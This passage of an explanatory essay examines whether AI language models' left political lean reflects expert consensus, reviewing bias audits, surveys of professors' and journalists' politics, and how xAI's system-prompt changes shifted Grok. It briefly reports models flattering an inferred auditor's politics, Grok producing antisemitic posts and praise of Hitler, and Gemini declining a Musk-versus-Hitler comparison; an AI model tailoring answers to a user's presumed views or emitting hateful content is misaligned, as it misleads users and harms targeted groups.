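But an answer can give both sides and still favour one. The critic had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the answers more strictly. On the questions that remained, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left's arguments, and 21.1% failed to give the right's arguments real consideration. On a broader measure that also covered framing and the quality of the evidence, 67.4% scored left of centre, though only 10.5% were solidly left. Claude was more balanced, with 15.8% of its answers centre-left and none further left.

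These scores are less secure than the left-only counts. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the *Post*'s own labels in 178 of 180 cases, but those labels recorded only which sides an answer presented, so they cannot confirm a model's judgement of how far an answer tilts. Still, GPT-5.5's remaining lean is on questions that divide ordinary Democrats from ordinary Republicans. The critic thinks expert consensus explains some of this lean, for instance on tariffs, and also blames the companies' international outlook and their training of assistants to be agreeable and avoid harm.

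### Honesty and harmlessness

Thilo Hagendorff makes that last cause into a full defence in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies train their models to be honest and harmless.
2. An honest model follows the best evidence and expert consensus, which conflict more often with the right, as on climate change and vaccines.
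3. A harmless model avoids hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, and so puts care and fairness first, as the left does.
4. Values that conservatives add, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity, are missing from the companies' guidelines.
5. A model trained this way must therefore lean left, and to call the lean a defect is to argue against the training.

Hagendorff supports the second step, the consensus version of the defence, with the experiment by Fulay and colleagues. He suggests that climate and public health explain their result, but their breakdown by topic makes that unlikely.

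The third step rests on values. Nearly everyone wants to avoid harm, but people disagree about who can suffer it and what can outweigh it. Opponents of abortion think it harms a child, while supporters of abortion rights think a ban harms the woman. An instruction to avoid harm favours neither side until someone decides whether a fetus counts, and no experiment can decide that. People could also use the instruction to argue against the death penalty, or for it if executions prevented murders.

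To support this step, Hagendorff says that left-led governments tend to spend less on the military and more on welfare, and that their countries tend to have less inequality and better public health. He concludes that left-leaning policies are preferable under ethical frameworks that prioritize avoiding harm. Even if these patterns are real, the conclusion depends on which framework one chooses. A voter who cares more about military strength or low taxes could read the same list as a case for the right.

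He acknowledges that harmlessness is "value-laden", and that an alignment built on right-wing values might give more weight to community, authority and sacredness. He still rejects neutrality, because he thinks it implies moral relativism or indifference to harm. This is a serious position, but it differs from Colbert's defence because he accepts that models take sides on questions that evidence does not settle, and argues that they take the correct side.

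*Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) tests which values models put first, using Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives accept those two but give more weight than liberals do to the other three. All seven models tested ranked care first and fairness second. The title quotes the reply from Jonathan Haidt, the theory's best-known proponent, when the team emailed him the result.

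The team recognises that a model's account of its own priorities is weak evidence of how it reaches an answer. They also gave the models a dozen established scales of political ideology, and most scored left of the typical American. Gemini, however, showed no measurable lean on them overall, though it ranked care and fairness first like the rest. This result and Gemini's record in the *Post*'s test, where it usually gave both sides within 30 words, count against the "must" in Hagendorff's conclusion.

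Models also shift away from left-leaning answers quite easily. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, presenting the asker as a conservative Republican moved the answers right eight times as far as presenting the asker as a progressive Democrat moved them left. Some of that difference may arise because the models started on the left and had less room to move further left. But if harmlessness required left-leaning answers, the asker's party should not have mattered so much.

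Neuman and colleagues offer a more philosophical defence of the lean. John Rawls proposed that just principles are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own race, class, sex or talents. A language model has no race or class, so the team suggests that its answers may come closer to that impartial view. But the people who wrote its training text had both, and the team concedes that the text is unrepresentative. Rawls's theory is also a liberal one, which many conservatives and libertarians reject.

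### Can there be experts on values?

Some philosophers would object to a sharp line between facts and values. Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that the two are entangled. Calling a punishment cruel, for example, both describes and condemns it. Many items on political tests combine facts and values in a similar way. A view on school vouchers depends partly on whether they improve children's results and partly on how much say parents should have.

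This matters for the 40-item example. Suppose that eight of the value items the model answered with the left turn out to depend mainly on facts, and that the facts favour the left each time. Expert agreement would then account for 8 of the 12 extra left answers instead of 4, so the defence would explain two-thirds of the lean instead of a third, even though the model's answers were the same. But entanglement can also weaken the defence, because some apparently empirical questions may also involve values, and experts' answers to them may partly express their own values.

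A bolder reply is that value questions have experts too. In "Moral Experts" (1972), Peter Singer argued that someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has time to gather information and think, should reach sound conclusions more often than someone who doesn't. If he is right, there may be an expert answer on the death penalty. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of academic philosophers, about 75% of those who answered the question on capital punishment thought it impermissible, and about 18% thought it permissible.

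Singer's argument is plausible when it comes to spotting bad reasoning, since a philosopher is more likely than most people to notice that an argument against executions would also rule out prisons. It is much less convincing as a reason to defer to philosophers' verdicts. Outsiders can judge doctors to some extent by whether their patients recover, but they have no similar way to check whether a philosopher was right about punishment. Neuman and colleagues themselves say that ethics and politics, unlike many other fields, have no accepted ground truth. The philosophers' majority is a reason to take the case against execution seriously, but it does not justify leaving out the case for it.

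### When a model should take a side

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall proposes that a model should say so when the evidence is overwhelming. When the evidence is mixed or the question depends on competing values, it should lay out the trade-offs and the main perspectives, and be open about uncertainty. Under this rule, a model should state flatly that vaccines do not cause autism, and should give both sides on the death penalty.

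The rule needs an exception for values that almost everyone shares. Hall recalls that in February 2024 Gemini declined to say whether Elon Musk tweeting memes or Hitler had harmed society more. The comparison is a value judgement, but few people would want to see the trade-offs laid out. Hall accepts that some matters of principle should outweigh the wish to appear neutral, and companies then have to decide which ones.

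OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) draws a similar line between facts and values. It lists five forms of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing political questions without good reason. One-sided coverage counts as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and the user has not asked for a single side. Factual disagreement with a user does not count as dismissing their view. A model can therefore contradict someone about vaccines without being biased, but it would be biased if it argued only for abolishing the death penalty without being asked to, however good its arguments.

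Hall and OpenAI disagree about who should judge whether a model is politically biased. OpenAI had one of its own models, GPT-5 thinking, grade answers to about 500 prompts. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, though that figure is low partly because few conversations are about politics. Hall objects that companies should not grade their own models, and that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. He would rather have the public judge. That works better for questions of value than for questions of fact, because a majority can be wrong about facts.

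Neither proposal gives a test for when a question is settled or a viewpoint is legitimate. Hall calls deciding when a question is settled "enormously difficult", and wants companies to publish how their models decide. Outside organisations would then check that the explanations were clear, but would not rule on the answers, because he does not want a small group of experts to determine what counts as truth.

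## The politics of academics and journalists

Premise 4 is that experts agree because of the evidence rather than because they share political views. This is harder to establish in the United States, where experts largely do share political views. Democrats outnumber Republicans among professors and journalists, the two professions whose writing features most in the inheritance version of the defence. However, the size of the imbalance varies greatly with how researchers measure it.

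### How far professors lean

The sociologists Neil Gross and Solon Simmons surveyed about 1,400 American professors in 2006. Roughly 44% called themselves liberal, 46% moderate and 9% conservative. Later researchers have mostly relied on public records, which don't depend on what a professor considers moderate. *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?* (Baum, Endara and Paulson, 2026) matched salary lists from 33 flagship state universities to voter files. At the average university, 41% of the faculty were Democrats and 12% Republicans, and most of the rest had no party or weren't registered to vote.

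Studies of more selective colleges find a wider gap. *Homogenous* (2018), by Mitchell Langbert, found no registered Republicans among professors at 39% of the leading liberal arts colleges it covered. The sample included 8,688 professors at 51 colleges, according to The Washington Times (2018). Langbert and Sean Stevens then studied 12,372 professors at 116 highly ranked colleges in 30 states for *Partisan registration of faculty in flagship colleges* (2021). The College Fix reports that they also found 2,081 of these professors had donated to Democrats and 22 had donated only to Republicans.

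| Measure | Professors covered | People on the left for each one on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Survey (Gross and Simmons) | All kinds of college | 5 |
| Voter files (Baum and colleagues) | 33 state flagships | 3.4 |
| Party registration (Langbert and Stevens) | 116 highly ranked colleges | 8.5 |
| Party registration (Langbert) | 51 liberal arts colleges | 10.4 |
| Donations (Langbert and Stevens) | Donors at the 116 colleges | 95 |

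The last figure describes the small, committed minority who give money, so it is a poor guide to professors in general. Registration figures also leave out the many professors who belong to neither party.

The discipline matters more to the defence than the overall ratio, because the defence relies on experts in the field relevant to each question. Langbert and Stevens found 27 Democrats for each Republican in sociology and almost as many in English, but only 3 in economics. Baum and colleagues had departmental data for 14 of the universities, where the Democratic share ranged from 35% in engineering to 63% in history. Medicine was among the fields with the most Republicans, but even there they made up no more than 15%. Economists and medical researchers, whose consensus the defence uses most, therefore lean left less than scholars in the humanities.

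European professors also lean left, but they stand out less. Herman van de Werfhorst's *Are universities left-wing bastions?* (2020) compared them with other professionals in a large European survey. The professors were further left on average, but their opinions varied about as much as those within other professions.

### How far journalists lean

Since 1971, researchers have surveyed American journalists about once a decade. *The American Journalist Under Attack* (Willnat, Weaver and Wilhoit, 2026) reports on the latest round, an online survey of 1,600 journalists in early 2022. About 36% identified as Democrats, 3.4% as Republicans and 52% as independents, according to Syracuse University's Newhouse School. The Republican share was 18% in 2002.

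Many of the independents probably lean toward one party. To avoid relying on party labels, the political scientists Hans Hassell, John Holbein and Matthew Miles looked at whom newspaper journalists followed on Twitter, as they explain in Good Authority. By that measure, the average political journalist was to the left of Barack Obama. But people follow accounts for work as well as out of sympathy. In *Journalists' networks* (2023), 49.6% of the journalists described themselves as liberal, 44.4% as moderate and 6.0% as conservative. Both methods find few conservatives, but they give different results for how far left the other journalists are.

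### Why they lean left

Academics and journalists lean left partly because people on the left are more likely to want these jobs. Baum and colleagues saw this sorting begin at one selective flagship university, where they linked students' transcripts to surveys and voter records. Students who arrived as liberals took more courses from Democrats, and the pattern was more than twice as strong in advanced courses as in introductory ones. Future professors come from the students who stay longest in a subject, so a department's lean can persist without anyone excluding conservatives.

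Exclusion of conservatives may add to academics' left lean. In a 2012 survey by Yoel Inbar and Joris Lammers, many social psychologists said they would be at least somewhat inclined to favour a liberal over an equally qualified conservative when hiring. But Gross and colleagues found little difference in how graduate programmes replied to enquiries from fictitious students who mentioned working for Obama's presidential campaign and from those who mentioned working for John McCain's.

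Education could also move people left. At the university that Baum and colleagues studied, the liberal share of students rose from 61% to 69% during college. To see whether professors caused this, the team compared students who took the same course when different people happened to be teaching it. Taking about three more courses with Democrats lowered a student's chance of becoming a Democrat by 0.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Students moved left in nearly every subject, and no more in departments with many Democrats. Classmates had a small effect. If learning the facts of a subject moved students left, one would expect sociology and engineering students to differ more. The study can't measure the overall effect of going to college, because everyone in it went.

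Neither explanation accounts well for the change over time. University employees gave about 40% of their political donations to Republicans between 1984 and 2000, but under 10% by 2021, according to federal records. Among scientists and engineers at large energy companies, the Republican share fell from about 50% to 10% within roughly a decade, which campus culture can hardly explain.

Republicans' attitude to science changed over the same years. In the 1970s they were slightly more likely than Democrats to have "a great deal" of confidence in the scientific community, according to Harvard Kennedy School (2026). By 2021 the figures in the General Social Survey were 32% for Republicans and 65% for Democrats. Oreskes and Conway (2022), in *From Anti-Government to Anti-Science*, trace the distrust to conservatives' hostility to regulation, which findings on pollution or climate often seem to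 call for. The gap is also partly due to Democrats, who came to trust scientists more.

This third explanation is the most favorable to premise 4. If climate scientists left the Republican party because it rejected their findings, then their findings shaped their politics. But this explanation applies only to fields whose findings the party rejected. English and sociology faculty lean much further left than engineering faculty, and disputes with Republicans over literary criticism or thermodynamics would not produce that difference. Self-selection explains it more easily.

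### Would a better-informed public move left?

If experts lean left because they know more, a better-informed public should lean left too. Political scientists estimate what such a public would want, which they call its "enlightened preferences". They ask people for their policy views, test their knowledge of politics, and record traits such as income, education, race and sex. They then use a statistical model to estimate how views vary with knowledge among otherwise similar people. From this they predict what each person would say if they had a top score on the knowledge test, and compare the average prediction with actual opinion.

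In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), Scott Althaus used American election surveys to simulate the opinions of a better-informed public. This simulated public was more progressive than the real one on social questions such as abortion and gay rights, but more conservative about the size and reach of government. On foreign policy it was less isolationist but less willing to use force.

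Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, used a similar method in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). His data came from a 1996 survey that asked 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists the same questions about the economy. He estimated what people would think if they had an economist's training but kept their own incomes, party loyalties and other characteristics. They would worry less about immigration and foreign aid, which would now count as a move to the left. They would also worry less about excessive profits and executive pay, which would be a move to the right.

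These estimates are rough, because people who choose to learn about politics or economics may differ from others in ways the surveys missed. Someone can also know who the chief justice is without knowing how a minimum wage affects employment. Still, both studies found that knowledge moves people left on some questions and right on others. Most language models score left on the economic scale of the Political Compass and libertarian on the social scale. Althaus's informed public would resemble them on the social scale but not the economic one, so knowledge alone probably doesn't explain the whole lean.

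### Does politics bend the findings?

A field can lean left and still report its results accurately. Jussim and colleagues (2023) doubt that a left-leaning field will do so on politicised topics, because science depends on colleagues motivated to find mistakes, and people rarely look hard for mistakes in conclusions they like. They guess that this scrutiny starts to fail when the left outnumbers the right by about 3 to 1, but say they have no evidence for that number. The ratio in economics is about 3 to 1, yet economists overwhelmingly reject rent control, a policy associated with the left.

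Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, looked for direct evidence of bias. They used an earlier experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams analysed the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers had said whether they wanted tougher or looser immigration laws. The teams produced 1,253 estimates of the effect, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

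Anti-immigration teams found a statistically significant negative effect in 11.9% of their estimates, compared with 2.8% for pro-immigration teams. Borjas and Breznau traced about two-thirds of the average gap between the two camps to five decisions, such as which countries to include and whether to count immigrants already in a country or new arrivals. Each choice was defensible, but when other researchers in the experiment reviewed the designs without knowing whose they were, they rated the moderate teams' designs highest and the pro-immigration teams' lowest.

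The result may not be robust. Auspurg and Brüderl reran the analysis in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026) and found that its grouping of researchers by discipline had effectively removed 80 estimates from four teams, all of which went against the hypothesis. A team alone in its disciplinary category has no other team to be compared with, so it doesn't affect the estimate. With those teams restored, the effect was no longer statistically significant. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post on the dispute, adds that none of 81 alternative analyses found a significant effect. Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that there was no coding error and that their conclusions stand.

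Both sides agree that the camps' raw averages differ little and that the gap grows only when the analysis adjusts for discipline. Only nine teams were anti-immigration, which is too few to establish a bias, but the uncertainty is wide enough that the data can't rule one out either.

Even if the effect is real, it would barely have changed the overall result. After adjustment, pro-immigration teams' estimates were 0.027 higher than those of moderate teams, and anti-immigration teams' were 0.057 lower. With 31 teams in the first group and nine in the second, the average across all 71 would shift by about 0.005, compared with a gap of 0.085 between the two groups. This assumes the moderate teams were unbiased, which they may not have been. But it suggests that a model that summarises many studies is safer than a reader who relies on one, provided that some people in the field disagree.

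*Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?* (Diego Reinero, Jay Van Bavel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether left-leaning findings in psychology hold up less well when someone repeats the study. The team took 194 studies that others had already tried to replicate and had people from across the political spectrum rate the slant of each study's summary. Left-leaning findings replicated as often as right-leaning ones, while strongly slanted findings in either direction held up slightly less well. The result is more credible because the team included researchers who expected different results and set its analysis in advance.

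Replication can expose a false result, but not a one-sided choice of questions. If psychologists studied only the prejudices of conservatives, they could report each one accurately and still leave readers thinking that liberals have none. A model trained on their papers would give the same slanted picture, even if every statement it repeated was true.

In *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results*, published in Scientific American, Reinero and Van Bavel say that peer review roots out groupthink. Borjas and Breznau cite an experiment that casts doubt on this. In it, Norwegian researchers judged the design of a fictitious study on relations between majority and minority groups, and they rated the same design higher when the study's conclusion suited the left.

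Hassell, Holbein and Miles tested whether journalists' politics affect which candidates they choose to cover. They emailed newspaper journalists on behalf of a fictitious candidate for the state legislature who wanted an interview, and randomly varied whether the candidate was very conservative or very progressive. The journalists were equally likely to respond to both. This is good evidence that journalists don't refuse to cover the other side, though the experiment didn't measure the tone of the articles they write.

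Readers' politics may affect news coverage more than reporters' politics do. *Partisan Bias in Message Selection* (Haselmayer, Wagner and Meyer, 2017) compared 1,496 party press releases from Austria's 2013 election campaign with 6,512 media reports, and found that news outlets were more likely to report messages from parties their readers favoured. A model's training text could therefore lean left because of which publications it includes, even if every reporter were impartial.

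### When a source's politics should lower trust

Pointing out that most climate scientists are Democrats doesn't refute any of their findings, since their politics don't change how fast the ice melts. But a source's politics can affect how much reason people have to trust it when they can't check the evidence themselves.

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and then hears an expert endorse it. If experts endorse such claims 90% of the time when they are true and 10% of the time when they are false, the reader should be 90% confident. If political sympathy makes experts endorse the claim 60% of the time even when it is false, the reader should be only 60% confident. If they would endorse it equally often whether it is true or false, the reader should stay at 50%. In all three cases, the claim is at least as likely to be true as it was before the experts spoke, despite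 any sympathy they have for it.

It is reasonable to trust experts less when they could easily have reached the same conclusion without the evidence. That is more likely when the result depends on many judgement calls, the field has few dissenters, and nobody can test the conclusion against later events. Estimates of how immigration affects social solidarity fit this description fairly well, unlike the finding that a vaccine tested on hundreds of thousands of children is safe. Experts' politics is a reason to trust them more when they reach a conclusion their own side dislikes, as economists do on rent control.

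### Do models inherit the lean from text?

The inheritance version requires the training text to lean left, and there is some direct evidence that it does. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined the documents used to train three families of open models and found more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the documents correlated at 0.88 with the models' stances. Eight issues is a small sample, but the result suggests that models lean furthest left on the issues where their training text does.

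*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were most left-libertarian in English and more centrist, or even right-leaning, in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian, depending on the model. Translation may explain some of this. But the evidence on taxes or crime is the same in every language, so the differences also suggest that models' politics depend partly on what people write in each language.

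David Rozado's comparisons of base models with finished assistants seem to contradict the idea that models inherit their lean from their pretraining text. In his 2024 study, the base models scored near the centre on political questionnaires, while the assistants built from such models scored to the left. If the pretraining text were responsible, the base models should lean left too.

However, a near-central score may just be noise, because base models often answer questionnaires incoherently. Rozado therefore added three other measures in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute. He counted how often the models used phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, had another model classify their policy recommendations, and measured how warmly they wrote about 290 public figures. On all three, base models leaned slightly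 left and assistants leaned further left. Rozado cautions that incoherent text could be hiding a larger lean in the base models, and that Democrats' favourite phrases, such as "health insurance", may simply be more common in English generally.

The lean most likely starts in the training text and grows in post-training. A base model can imitate almost anyone who writes online. Post-training narrows it to the voice of a polite, careful and well-informed helper, and people who write like that may be further left than the average author on the web. The assistant would then get its lean from educated writers in particular, as in the inheritance version, but nobody has yet shown that this is how it happens.

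### Moving Grok to the right

Krugman drew a stronger conclusion from Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, suggesting that a company can't move a model to the right without making it vile. The *New York Times* tested how far xAI had moved Grok. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* (2025), reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under different versions of its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation.

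Between May and 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers moved right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the *Times* passage that FlowingData quotes. A few sentences of instruction had shifted most of the answers, but not all in the direction Musk wanted.

Grok's changing answers to one question had little to do with evidence. In May, it declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, it answered that right-wing violence tended to be more deadly, which several studies support, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". In July, after xAI had instructed it to be "politically incorrect", it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. No new research had appeared that would explain the change. A version of Grok that xAI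 sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers, like those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

Grok's praise of Hitler followed the same "politically incorrect" instruction, which gives Krugman some support. But the instruction was to be offensive rather than conservative, and the web text used to train models includes plenty of offensive material. The 11 July version was instead instructed to be independent and not to trust mainstream media blindly, and it was further right on most economic questions. Rozado had also trained an experimental model, RightwingGPT, on conservative text, and it gave mostly right-leaning policy recommendations. By October 2026 Grok 4.7 was choosing Republicans in most midterm races. Companies can evidently build a right-leaning model that is fit for ordinary use, but Krugman's argument still holds on whether such a model can lean right on climate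 or vaccines and stay accurate.
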